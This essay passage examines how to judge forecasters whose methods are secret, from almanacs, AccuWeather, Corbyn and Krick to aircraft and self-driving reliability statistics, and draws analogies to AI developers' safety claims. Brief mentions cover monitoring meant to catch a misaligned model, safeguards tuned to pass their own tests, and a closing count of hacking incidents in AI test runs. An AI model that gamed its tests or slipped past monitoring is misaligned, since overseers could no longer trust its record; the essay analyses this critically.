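The bluffing plans require Bob to see each day's weather before he makes the next forecast. A daily forecaster can do this, but an almanac publisher who prints a whole year's forecasts at once cannot adjust later forecasts in response to the weather. Bob also has to know the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no plan is sure to work if he doesn't know which test Alice will use, or even the odds of each. Forecasters often know how their customers or critics will score them. AI developers are in an even stronger position, since they choose and run many of the tests themselves.

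The theorems also allow Bob unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra's review describes a quick test that he could pass only by factoring very large numbers, a task with no known fast method on ordinary computers. The theorems further assume that Alice knows nothing in advance about how the weather behaves, whereas real testers have long weather records. Even modest knowledge can help her. For example, Olszewski and Sandroni's result does not extend to a case where she knows that the chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%.

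These theorems show that passing a test of calibration, or another test of that kind, is not enough to rule out a bluff, but they are not a reason to suspect everyone with a good record. They mostly don't apply to AI developers, because they are about long series of numerical probabilities with an outcome for each. When a developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", there is no number to score and there may be no outcome for decades. This makes bluffing easier, since a bluffer could make the same claim without a clever randomised plan.

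### How long a clean record has to be

For many safety claims, the best possible record is a long run of trials without a single failure. Suppose each trial independently has a probability *p* of failing. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

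Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 such trials, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

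The bound means that if the failure rate were any higher, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being that safe. Under this rule, a system that only just meets its target is also unlikely to pass. If it fails once in a million trials on average, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure, while a system that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance.

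Some claims about AI can be tested at this scale. A filter that handles a million requests a day reaches three million in three days. But the rule holds only if somebody notices every failure and the trials are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question may provide little more evidence than one trial. For a claim about catastrophes, the natural trial is closer to a year of operation than to a single request. Three years without a catastrophe put the upper bound on the annual chance at 63% (the exact formula is needed for so few trials). Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

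### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before large language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit makes sense because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

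Their analysis was Bayesian, which means it starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no idea of the rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, this would take about 114 years.

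Finding and fixing faults gets slower too. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a military-style command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults are those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

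Self-driving cars later brought the argument to a wider audience. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were having 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In a statement quoted in Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Companies have since driven much further, so the figures are now mainly useful as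 an illustration.

Less serious failures are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Fortune also reports that the US had 32,028 road deaths and 2.29 million road injuries in 2013, or about 70 injuries for every death. We can therefore tell that a car injures people too often long before we have enough data to judge its death rate. But estimating deaths from injuries assumes that self-driving cars crash in roughly the same ways as human drivers. For AI, nobody knows how many minor incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two have the same causes.

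### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI developers change theirs often. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can undermine an old record, because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. To be confident that it hasn't, someone has to run the repaired system for a long time. On a strict reading, a filter's three million clean trials no longer count once the developer updates it. The developer may have good reason to think that the update left the important parts alone, but an outsider can't confirm this without seeing what changed.

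If a safeguard such as an output filter is separate from the model, more of its track record can still apply after the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions simple and separate for a related reason. But the new model may produce text unlike any the filter has processed.

New users also matter, because a failure rate applies to a system in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to work out one rate from the other. A model that has behaved well with a few hundred trusted companies has not been used by the people most likely to misuse it, so its track record has to start again when it is opened to the public.

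An observer can also treat each old version as a single trial of the company's method. If *n* products made by the same method have all met their safety requirement, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next one will also meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, the ninth model would still have a 10% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because the formula treats the new product as similar to the old ones. AI developers usually release a new model because it can do things that earlier models could not.

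### What it is worth to know the method

An observer who knows something about how a system was made can combine that knowledge with its track record. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior knowledge counts as a number of hours of operation without failure. If it is worth *b* hours and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least another *b* + *t* hours without failing. An observer who wants this figure to be a million hours but can test for only a thousand needs prior knowledge worth the other 999,000.

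Secrecy therefore changes how much a track record can prove. An engineer with good evidence about the method may be justified in using a large *b*, but an outsider who knows nothing about it has to start with *b* near zero. The two can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same thousand clean hours.

Justifying a large *b* is the harder problem. Bridge builders have a well-tested theory of how structures behave, and can design a bridge to carry much more than it ever will. Software has no close equivalent, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. Failure records for other systems built in the same way would help, but companies have little reason to share them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that after twenty years engineers still could not agree on how much reliability to infer from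 the use of recommended methods. They called for ways to "counter market-driven incentives to secrecy". An AI developer that disclosed its training methods would give outsiders a better starting point, but how much better would depend on what is known about other models trained that way.

Even a well-informed safety argument may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner designs have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% are much worse than their certificates imply and have one in a hundred. Without further information, the risk on a new design is:

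0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument for the design is mistaken. A backup argument can reduce the risk considerably. If the maker could show that even a bad design would have at most one accident in 10,000 flights, the overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000. For an AI developer, a backup argument might be that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model before it did serious harm.

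A track record can quickly expose a claim that is badly wrong. A design that crashes once in a hundred flights is very unlikely to complete 1,000 without an accident. In Strigini's original example, 1,000 clean flights would lower the estimated risk from one in a thousand to about one in seven million. But if the bad designs crashed once in 10,000 flights, the same 1,000 clean flights would only lower the chance of having a bad one from 10% to about 9%. Examining the design would find the fault sooner.

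## Trials of weather forecasters who kept their methods secret

Meteorologists have scored several forecasters who kept all or part of their methods secret. A well-known almanac did no better than the long-term average for the date and place, and neither did a company's daily forecasts for more than about ten days ahead. The testers could show this without knowing the methods. Four seasonal forecasters usually beat the average, but often did no better than a forecast that the current season's weather would continue. An independent test of gale forecasts favoured the forecaster, but its result was much harder to interpret.

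### Almanacs

The *Old Farmer's Almanac* is an American yearbook that has printed weather forecasts for about two centuries. The University of Washington's *On the Weather Forecasts made by the Old Farmer's Almanac* (2010) reports that the founder's secret formula is supposedly kept in a black box in an office in Dublin, New Hampshire. The publishers say they have refined the formula and use solar activity, especially sunspots, but they give few details. They prepare each year's forecasts the previous summer or autumn and claim 80% accuracy.

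Many of the forecasts cover several days in a few words, which makes them hard to score. Paul Knight of Penn State gave an example from the *Farmers' Almanac*, a separate publication, where the whole forecast for November 5 to 10 was "sunny/cool". If four of the six days were sunny and two of those were mild, one judge might call the forecast right and another wrong. *Quality of Weather Forecasts* (Mailier, Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2006) concluded that nobody can score such a forecast objectively unless the forecaster has a technical definition of the words.

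In 1997, Jolliffe and Jolliffe tried a partial remedy for vague forecasts. A judge compares the day's weather with the forecast for that day and with forecasts for unrelated days, such as the same date a year earlier. If the forecast for that day fits no better than the others, the forecaster has shown no skill. Vague wording doesn't help the forecaster under this test, because a phrase that fits almost any weather will also fit the wrong days. Judges can still disagree about which forecast fits best.

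The almanac also gives monthly figures for temperature and precipitation, which are easier to check. In 1981 John Walsh and David Allen of the University of Illinois published a test of 60 monthly forecasts at 32 weather stations across the United States. They checked whether the almanac had correctly predicted if each month would be warmer or cooler, and wetter or drier, than normal. It was right 50.7% of the time for temperature and 51.9% for precipitation, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

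Neighbouring stations tend to have similar weather, so this test had far fewer independent trials than 60 × 32 = 1,920. But the result is damaging even if only the 60 months count, because a forecaster who was right 80% of the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 31 or fewer right out of 60. The publishers have one possible reply, because they do not make clear whether the 80% refers to the monthly figures or to the worded forecasts, as the University of Washington article points out.

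The same article describes a test of the almanac's winter forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from 1990 to 2002. The correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal was about zero for temperature and −0.2 for precipitation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With about 60 winter months, chance alone produces a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.2 about one time in eight, so the negative figure is weak evidence that the precipitation forecasts were worse than chance.

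In *Almanac Forecasts*, McNulty (1990) compared the almanac's monthly forecasts for the central Great Plains with climatology, the region's average for each month. McNulty, who worked for the National Weather Service in Topeka, Kansas, used 84 consecutive forecasts, from November 1982 to October 1989.

| | Almanac | Climatology |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature error | 5.30°F | 3.99°F |
| Months with a temperature error above 10°F | 13 | 3 |
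| Average precipitation error | 1.71 inches | 1.45 inches |
| Months with a precipitation error above 4 inches | 7 | 4 |

The almanac's skill was therefore about −33% for temperature and −18% for precipitation. McNulty checked both sets of forecasts against the weather in Topeka alone, which averages 1.7 degrees warmer than the region. A perfect regional forecast would have looked too cold there, but the same bias affected climatology.

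McNulty also tested whether luck could explain the difference. The difference in temperature was barely significant at the 5% level, and the difference in precipitation was not significant. But his published figures show that he compared the average bias of the two sets of forecasts, in which warm errors cancel cold ones. His test is evidence that the almanac's forecasts were colder than climatology, but it doesn't show that they were less accurate. The almanac's 13 large temperature errors, against 3 for climatology, are better evidence that its forecasts were less accurate.

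Small tests can make an almanac look worse than it is. Weather Underground quotes consulting meteorologist Jan Null's finding that the almanac's monthly temperature forecasts were wrong in 8 months out of 12. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that badly about one time in five. Readers' impressions are even less reliable. In a Northern Public Radio (2012) report on a winter when the almanac's snow forecast was wrong, a reader said that other forecasters seemed to be wrong just as often.

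### AccuWeather's forecasts for weeks ahead

In August 2013, AccuWeather, a private forecasting company in Pennsylvania, began publishing daily forecasts for the next 45 days. Forecasters have well-understood methods for the first few days, but a critic complained in Daily Kos' *Here's a list of reasons why AccuWeather's new 45 day forecasts are* that the company was not saying exactly how it would predict wet or warm spells in the later weeks. The same post quotes the meteorologist Steve Tracton: "There cannot be skill at those ranges – it goes back to chaos theory." Small errors in measurements of today's weather grow as a forecast runs forward, until the prediction for a particular day has little to do with the real weather.

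Tracton argued from theory, but a secret method might in principle have found something the theory had missed. Jon Nese, a professor of meteorology at Penn State, had his students test AccuWeather's long-range forecasts. He described the test in a guest article for the *Washington Post*, which now also appears as ZestSync's *Students put AccuWeather long-range forecasts to the test*.

The students collected AccuWeather's forecasts of the daily high temperature for 15 US cities at 7:30 every morning for 93 days, from September 2 to December 3, 2013. Nese separately collected the same forecasts to catch mistakes. The students then averaged the errors for each lead time, from one day ahead to 45. For comparison, they also scored the normal high for each date, based on averages from 1981 to 2010, as if it were a forecast.

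Three days ahead, 85% of AccuWeather's forecasts were within 5°F of the observed high, and only 2% were wrong by 11°F or more. Its advantage over climatology disappeared at 9 to 11 days, depending on the city. At 15 days, 32% of its forecasts were wrong by 11°F or more, compared with 22% for climatology.

It may seem odd that a forecaster with modern equipment could do worse than a table of averages. The explanation is that a specific forecast adds errors of its own if the forecaster has no information about that day. Let σ be the typical size of the real temperature's departures from normal, τ the typical size of the forecast's departures from normal, and *r* the correlation between them. The average squared error is then:

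σ² + τ² − 2*r*στ

Forecasting the normal temperature every day makes τ zero, so the average squared error is σ². Suppose the forecasts vary as much as real weather does, so that τ = σ. If the forecaster knows nothing about the day (*r* = 0), the average squared error doubles to 2σ². The forecaster needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat climatology.

A forecaster with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore fail a test like Nese's while still knowing something useful. AccuWeather defended its product by saying, in a description quoted by Daily Kos, that customers could use the forecasts to spot trends, such as warmer or wetter spells. The students scored individual days, so they did not test that claim directly. A direct test would average the forecasts over a week or more and check whether the weeks that AccuWeather expected to be warm were warmer than normal. A meteorologist writing for AGU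 (2013), the American Geophysical Union, rejected forecasts of daily highs and lows beyond seven days but accepted that forecasters have some skill in predicting whether a region will be warmer or wetter than usual.

But AccuWeather also encouraged people to rely on forecasts for particular days. In April 2016 it extended its daily forecasts to 90 days and, according to Connecticut Public's *AccuWeather Launches '90-Day Forecast' To Help You Plan Ahead* (2016), promoted them for planning weddings, baseball games and outdoor concerts. Three months ahead, it forecast sun with a shower, a high of 86 and a low of 75 for Washington, D.C., on July 11. A couple choosing a wedding date needs to know the weather on that day, so Nese's test was fair for this use. But the test covered only high temperatures in a single autumn, and AccuWeather may have changed its method before 2016.

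After a former television meteorologist called the longer forecasts ridiculous, the company defended them by citing its credentials. "We are a scientific company," it replied in Philadelphia magazine's *AccuWeather Claims It Can Predict What the Weather Will Be 90 Days*. A better answer would have been scores comparing its forecasts for 11 to 90 days ahead with climatology. Outsiders kept checking the forecasts, and in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Snow on March 6*, a journalist offered to track the one for a reader's wedding in Washington state. That 90-day forecast was for a high of 65 and a chance of a shower. The journalist added that, judging by the newspaper's own monitoring and Penn State's, the reader did not need to prepare for rain yet.

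### Four long-range forecasters on one scale

Long-range forecasters have an easier task if they predict only whether a whole season will be warmer or wetter than usual. Preisendorfer and Mobley (1982), in *Climate Forecast Verifications, U.S. Mainland, 1974-82*, compared such forecasts from four forecasters or teams working independently: Jerome Namias of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, Donald Gilman and three colleagues at the National Weather Service, Art Douglas of Creighton University, and Preisendorfer himself with Tim Barnett. Only Barnett and Preisendorfer had published their method. According to the report, the other methods were "largely unpublished" because they were complex and still experimental.

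All four had drawn maps of the same area in the same format, so their forecasts could be scored without anyone asking about their methods. Each map showed whether the season would be below normal, normal or above normal at each of 99 points, with each category covering a third of past seasons. Madge Sullivan at Scripps copied the original maps by hand into a digital record covering 33 seasons, though Douglas had temperature forecasts for only 19 of them.

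One of the scores was a penalty of 1 for each point wrong by one category and 2 for each point wrong by two. Random guesses would on average get 33 points right, 44 wrong by one category and 22 wrong by two, for a penalty of 88. A forecaster who knew nothing could reduce the average penalty to about 66 by writing "normal" everywhere, because that is never wrong by two categories. Preisendorfer and Mobley therefore also counted the errors of one category separately, since a forecaster who hedges by writing "normal" makes many of them.

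The four generally did better than random guesses and better than forecasting "normal" everywhere. But they often did no better than persistence, which here meant using the current season's map as the forecast for the next. Without that comparison, all four would have looked more skilful than they were. They also did worse on precipitation than on temperature.

A single season was a poor guide to which forecaster was better. Namias made his best temperature forecast for spring 1975, when the National Weather Service made one of its worst, but in winter 1978 the reverse was true. A customer who tried both for only one season could have concluded that either was better.

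Preisendorfer and Mobley also reported that a very simple rule almost always beat all four. At each point, the rule predicted the category that had most often followed the present one. The comparison was unfair to the experts, because Preisendorfer and Mobley built the rule from the same 33 seasons they used to score it. They argued that this would make little difference in a much longer record, but in 33 seasons it could make a large one. Each point had 32 changes from one season to the next, or about 11 starting from each category. If the weather were completely random, the most common of three outcomes in 11 trials would still account for about 48% of them on average. A rule built this way would therefore seem to be right at about 48 of the 99 points, when chance gives 33 and the report's threshold for statistical significance is 41.

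AI developers can make the same mistake if they adjust a safeguard until it passes a set of tests and then report its score on those tests. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether this has happened. Preisendorfer and Mobley explained how they built the rule, so their readers can tell whether they made this mistake.

### Piers Corbyn's solar weather technique

The favourable result concerns Piers Corbyn, a British physicist whose company, WeatherAction, sold forecasts months ahead to insurers, utilities and supermarkets. The Irish Times' *Seeking the solar solution* reported that he refused to reveal his "solar weather technique" in case someone else took it. He said it relied on a connection between the sun's activity and the weather. Most meteorologists thought any such connection was far too weak to be useful in forecasting.

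Corbyn revealed a little more about his method at a conference in London in 2009. According to The Register's *Renegade weatherman drops his kimono* (2009), a sympathetic account, he looked for bursts of particles and radiation from the sun and took into account its 22-year magnetic cycle and the influence of the moon. He said he could predict the bursts but did not disclose how, which frustrated his supporters as much as his critics.

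The article also credits Corbyn with an 85% success rate but does not define success. Years earlier, a magazine had described him as having a better prediction record. Andy Yeatman of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, replied in Times Higher Education's *Met. Office and Piers* (1997) that, to his knowledge, Corbyn had never published accuracy figures for his forecasts.

Corbyn offered his betting record as proof instead. He bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill and claimed to win four out of five bets. Betting has some of the qualities of a good test, since the bookmaker and the customer agree on the wording beforehand and the customer loses money by being wrong. But the share of bets won means little without the odds. If Corbyn had placed 20 bets that each had an even chance, he would have won 16 or more by luck only about 0.6% of the time. If each bet had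 an 80% chance, he would have won 16 on average without any forecasting skill.

The odds varied widely. The Independent reported that one Christmas William Hill offered even money on a wet day and 7-1 on severe gales, and Corbyn bet £240 on thunderstorms, rain and gales. A bettor could make a good profit by winning only one in five bets at 7-1, but would lose money by winning four in five at 1-5, so an outsider would need a full list of the bets, with the date, stake and odds of each, to judge the record. Corbyn also chose which bets to place, so even a complete list would cover only the forecasts he felt most confident about.

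Yeatman explained that the Met Office used only historical weather data, not its own forecasts, when it advised William Hill on the odds for Corbyn's bets. A profit would therefore suggest that Corbyn could beat climatology by more than the bookmaker's margin, which would be impressive for forecasts made months ahead, but it would not show that he could beat the Met Office. According to The Register, bookmakers eventually banned him from betting on his forecasts. They presumably expected to lose money, but that could have been for reasons other than his solar technique working, such as odds that were too generous.

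In *A verification of UK gale forecasts by the 'solar weather technique'*, Wheeler (2001) independently scored the gale forecasts that Corbyn had prepared 6 to 11 months in advance for October 1995 to September 1997. Wheeler found that the forecasts were more successful than chance could readily explain, although their success differed greatly between seasons. He recommended testing them over a longer period.

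Wheeler was right to look at the seasons separately, because gales are more common in winter. Suppose they occur on 30% of winter days and 5% of summer days, and a forecaster predicts gales on the same shares of days, chosen at random. In each season the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, so Peirce's score is zero. But if we combine equal numbers of winter and summer days, the hit rate is 26% and the false alarm rate is 16%, which gives a score of 0.11. The forecaster would seem to have some skill just from knowing that gales are more common in winter.

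Dividing the results by season also makes a lucky success more likely. If a forecaster with no skill has a 5% chance of an impressive result in each season, the chance of at least one across the four seasons is about 19%. Two years include only two winters, and one stormy spell can bring gales on several days, so there are fewer independent events than gales. If the technique did work much better in some seasons, an explanation of the method might have shown why. Without one, an outsider couldn't tell a real seasonal effect from chance.

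What someone should conclude from the result also depends on how plausible they found the technique beforehand. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that luck had a 2% chance of producing a result as good as Wheeler's, and that a working technique would be certain to produce one. A meteorologist who had given the technique a 0.1% chance of working should now give it about 5%, while someone who had started at 20% should now be at about 93%. Corbyn could have narrowed this gap by explaining the physics, but he would have had to give up his secret.

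The alternative, as Wheeler suggested, was a longer record. MoneyWeek mentions one later attempt, by a blogger who scored six months of forecasts in 2012 and judged Corbyn to be "about 70% accurate". Like Finley's 96.6% for his tornado forecasts, that number is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate someone with no skill would have been. Outsiders also couldn't simply add later results to Wheeler's, because Corbyn may have changed his technique in the meantime and they had no way to know.

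### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how professionals can judge a new method by its public record. In June 2025 the company announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters could see the model's live predictions alongside those from the models they already used. The model predicted storm paths very well in that year's hurricane season.

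AccuWeather's later forecasts failed to beat the long-term average, and competing with established hurricane models is much harder than that. But one season is a small sample of storms, and a method that is accurate on average can still forecast an unusual storm badly.

Unlike Corbyn, who kept his method secret, DeepMind has published a paper describing its model, so other researchers can examine the general design. But forecasters still can't follow how the model arrives at its forecast for a particular storm, because models of this kind depend on a huge number of values, learned from past weather, that nobody can read as an explanation. In daily use, forecasters therefore rely heavily on the model's track record, and they can check each new forecast within days.

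### What made a trial informative

In the most informative trials, the testers could get all the forecasts without relying on the forecaster to select them. Nese's students downloaded theirs each morning, and McNulty copied his from seven years of printed almanacs. The forecasts were also given as numbers or fixed categories, and the testers compared them with a baseline that required no special knowledge, such as the normal temperature for the date.

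Larger claims of accuracy also took fewer forecasts to test. If a forecaster claims to be right 80% of the time on questions where a coin would be right half the time, about 20 independent forecasts are usually enough to distinguish that accuracy from chance. If the real figure is 52%, it takes nearly 4,000. Extravagant claims about secret methods are therefore quick to test, but a small, real advantage could go unnoticed for decades if the forecaster makes only a few predictions a year.

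None of the testers needed to know the forecaster's method to show that the forecasts were poor. The method mattered when the results were good, because people then had to decide whether the success would continue. The National Hurricane Center can keep checking DeepMind's model against every new storm.

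## Disputes over how secret forecasters should be tested

McNulty could score the *Old Farmer's Almanac* without asking its publishers, because anyone could buy a copy. A test is harder to arrange when the forecasts go only to paying clients, or when the forecaster says the test is unfair. The two sides then have to agree on which events count, what the forecasts must beat, who keeps score and who suffers if the result is bad. US government meteorologists and private forecasters fought over these points around 1900. Critics and admirers of Irving Krick, who sold forecasts for months and years ahead, later fought over them too. In 2010 a BBC journalist tried to get everyone to accept the rules before scoring began, but reportedly failed to persuade most of the forecasters.

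### The Weather Bureau and the "long-rangers"

At the start of the twentieth century, the US Weather Bureau did not regularly forecast more than 48 hours ahead. Private "long-rangers" sold predictions for the coming month, season or year, often based on the planets or sunspots. Some ran lucrative subscription services, according to the historian Pietruska (2018). Willis Moore, who led the Bureau from 1895 to 1913, tried to drive the long-rangers out of business.

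B. S. Pague, the Bureau's forecaster in Portland, Oregon, gave the official view in an 1897 pamphlet, Pague and Blandford's *On the North Pacific Slope*. He called forecasts based on the planets "manifestly inaccurate, vague, and misleading", and complained that their makers claimed a great victory whenever one came true. A neutral scorer with a complete list of predictions could have settled that complaint. But Pague also wrote that predictions made by methods unknown to scientific bureaus were generally baseless and deserved no consideration, which implied that there was no point in testing them.

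Pague put the Bureau's own success rate at 85 to 90%, which he thought very commendable. Like Finley, he gave no reference forecast to compare it with. Pague also made forecasts months ahead himself. On April 20, 1895, when the first summer weather pattern appeared, his office announced that fair weather would be more likely than rain until the first winter pattern, which arrived on November 12. This was a modest forecast, since Portland summers are usually dry. Unlike many long-range forecasters, Pague printed his rule, with charts, so anyone with weather maps could try it in later years.

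In 1894 Congress made counterfeiting a weather forecast punishable by a $500 fine or ninety days in prison, as Pietruska describes in *A Tornado is Coming!* The law did not cover forecasters who were wrong under their own names, so it was little help to Moore. In March 1904 he admitted that he was "at a loss to know how to defend the public" against long-range forecasters.

That year Moore tried publicity. His *Letter warning against long-range weather forecasts* (1904) called such forecasts inaccurate and likely to do harm. He also directed the preparation of a 68-page bulletin, Garriott's *Long-range weather forecasts* (1904), which included C. M. Woodward's examination of a theory about planetary equinoxes. Refuting a theory gives people a good reason to doubt the forecasts based on it, but critics can do this only if the forecaster has revealed a theory.

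Alton Elmer, who managed the Weather Forecast Company in St. Paul, Minnesota, did not match the official description of a fraud. He sold forecasts for three days and for a month ahead, and made his newspaper forecasts from the Bureau's morning weather map. He claimed his success rate was often higher than the Bureau's and offered newspaper editors a free trial. The editor of the *St. Paul Dispatch* called the forecasts "an unqualified success".

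In July 1904 the *Monthly Weather Review* included Elmer in a list of "fake forecasters". Cleveland Abbe, the Bureau's head meteorologist, later apologised in print and called him "an honest long-range forecaster" who had used the weather map responsibly. In a reply printed below the apology, Elmer called long-range forecasting "impracticable unless mixed with guesswork, i.e., lying", and blamed newspaper editors for demanding sensational predictions. Abbe cleared Elmer because of his methods and honesty, and did not settle whether he had really beaten the Bureau.

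Elmer's free trial was a reasonable offer, because an editor would receive every forecast before the weather arrived and could keep the full list. But a short trial is weak evidence of skill. If it lasted 14 days in a town where seven days in ten are dry, someone who forecast dry weather every day would have more than a one-in-three chance of being right at least 11 times. Elmer's comparison with the Bureau was also hard to make fairly, because the weather is harder to predict three days ahead than one. The Bureau usually offered no forecast for the third day, so the fair reference for that day was climatology or persistence.

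Neither side had a neutral judge. The Bureau was condemning its competitors, and an editor who wanted sensational predictions was not a good judge either. Errors also had unequal consequences. Pietruska argues in *Looking Forward* that long-range forecasters won public acclaim each time they were right and the Bureau was wrong, and that a single prediction could make or break a reputation.

Elmer's judge was a rival, whereas AI developers mostly judge themselves, and may keep a veto over outside reviews such as METR's.

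### What Irving Krick disclosed

Irving Krick founded Caltech's meteorology department and began selling forecasts in the 1930s. He had 200 companies and 260 radio stations as clients by 1957, according to Time's *Prophets for Profit*. He dismissed critics of his methods.

Krick had explained part of his method in a Caltech alumni magazine in December 1938. He wrote that the main storms in the United States form where cold polar air meets warm tropical air. The position of these boundaries seemed to depend on large areas of high pressure in the subtropics, which he called "centers of action". A forecaster who knew the centres' average positions over the coming months could work out where storms would be most frequent, and therefore which regions would be unusually wet or cold. That year all the centres were several hundred miles north and west of their usual positions. He said this was why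 southern California was getting less rain than normal, and he expected unusually heavy rain and snow along most of the Atlantic coast.

Another meteorologist could check much of this reasoning, but not the most important step, because Krick said the positions of the air streams were predictable for a month or more but gave no rule for predicting them. He also described the centres as fairly stationary on average. If he was mainly assuming that centres already out of place would stay there, his forecast was a form of persistence. A fair test would then have to compare his forecasts with simple persistence, which the four forecasters in Preisendorfer and Mobley's study often failed to beat.

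In 1938 Krick accepted that nobody could yet forecast daily weather over long periods, but by 1957 he insisted that it could be forecast several years ahead. He now relied on a theory that weather repeats itself in wavelike patterns, and rented a Univac computer for $50,000 a year to process 60 years of data. Burroughs (1996), in *Obituary*, described the technique Krick used during the Second World War, which matched current conditions to similar ones from the past 40 years and assumed that similar weather would follow. Knowing this general method would not be enough to reproduce a forecast. Someone would also need to know how Krick decided which past weather was most similar, and what he did when two good matches had led to different outcomes. Because his methods changed, his successes in the 1930s were weak evidence that his forecasts in the 1950s were reliable.

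Official meteorologists objected mainly to how far ahead Krick claimed he could forecast. In 1957 the Weather Bureau refused to predict more than five days ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Irving P. Krick; Pioneering Meteorologist, Rainmaker* reported that the National Weather Service and most private consultants still doubted that reliable long-range forecasts were scientifically possible. Burroughs concluded that Krick's matching technique had not held up well over time.

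Krick's supporters could answer that officials had been slow to accept new methods before. From 1932 Krick had made forecasts for airlines using air-mass analysis, a Norwegian technique that follows large bodies of warm and cold air. Time magazine reported around 1937 that the Bureau was cautiously announcing good results with the same technique, and that it blamed its small budget for keeping it from doing more. The Bureau's disapproval alone therefore did not show that a method was useless.

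The end of Krick's programme at Caltech in 1948 is not good evidence against his forecasts either. According to a summary of a history of the programme by J. M. Lewis, reproduced in *Irving P. Krick and long-range weather forecasting* (Colvin, 2001), it closed because mixing private business with academic work fell into disfavour under a new head of the institute.

### Testimonials and "testing by usage"

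Krick's best-known testimonial came from Harris Hanshue, the president of Western Air Express, who found Krick's forecasts 96.1% accurate. Like Finley's 96.6%, the figure means little without a baseline, such as the score for always forecasting weather good enough to fly. Airlines also mainly need to know about the next flight, so the figure is probably weak evidence of how accurate his forecasts were for months ahead.

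Hanshue also estimated that Krick had saved the airline $35,000 in a year. Money can be a better measure than the share of correct forecasts, because an airline loses money both when it cancels flights needlessly and when it sends them into bad weather. But the saving should also be compared with a baseline, such as what the airline would have saved by using the Weather Bureau's free forecasts. If that were $30,000, Krick's forecasts would have been worth only another $5,000.

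Colvin, an admirer, credited Krick with 85% accuracy for forecasts up to two years ahead. Pague had claimed 85 to 90% for forecasts of a day or two, and a sympathetic journalist credited Corbyn's solar forecasts with 85%. These figures cannot all describe equally difficult predictions.

In *Letter to Mr. William E. Colby from Mr. Paul J. Caubin*, Caubin (1973), vice-president for marketing at Krick's firm, offered the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency a "unique" method of forecasting months or years ahead. He complained of "scientific jealousies" and obstruction by government bureaus, and asked for "proper testing by usage". He said that in 1946 the firm had forecast the drought of the 1950s, and that as early as 1969 it had warned clients about Hurricane Agnes, which struck in 1972.

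How impressive the hurricane forecast was depends on what the firm told its clients. Predicting three years ahead that a hurricane would reach the east coast in a particular week would be astonishing, but predicting a stormy season would not. Caubin enclosed some supporting documents, but in his letter he does not give the forecast's wording or say how many of the firm's forecasts failed.

He also cited forecasts for presidential inaugurations from 1957 to 1973. Krick had forecast sunshine for the first of these, Eisenhower's second, 17 days ahead, and the sun came out just as the president stepped onto the reviewing stand. Five inaugurations took place in that period. Someone who always forecast fine weather would have about a 3% chance of being right all five times if each day had an even chance of fine weather, and about a 17% chance if fine weather was 70% likely. Krick's record should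 have been compared with Washington's usual January weather. Comparing him with the Weather Bureau, which had declined to make a forecast, made it too easy for him to look good.

"Testing by usage" lets the client, who suffers the consequences of a bad forecast, judge the forecaster. This makes some sense because a film producer knows better than a statistician which forecasts are useful on a film set. But satisfied clients are weak evidence of skill. Suppose a firm advises each of its 200 clients on a separate yes-or-no question every year and is right half the time by luck. After three years, about 25 clients will have had correct advice every time, and they are the ones most likely to stay and write testimonials.

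Like Hanshue's 96.1%, Anthropic's count of three hacking incidents in 141,006 test runs means little to an outsider who doesn't know what the runs covered.

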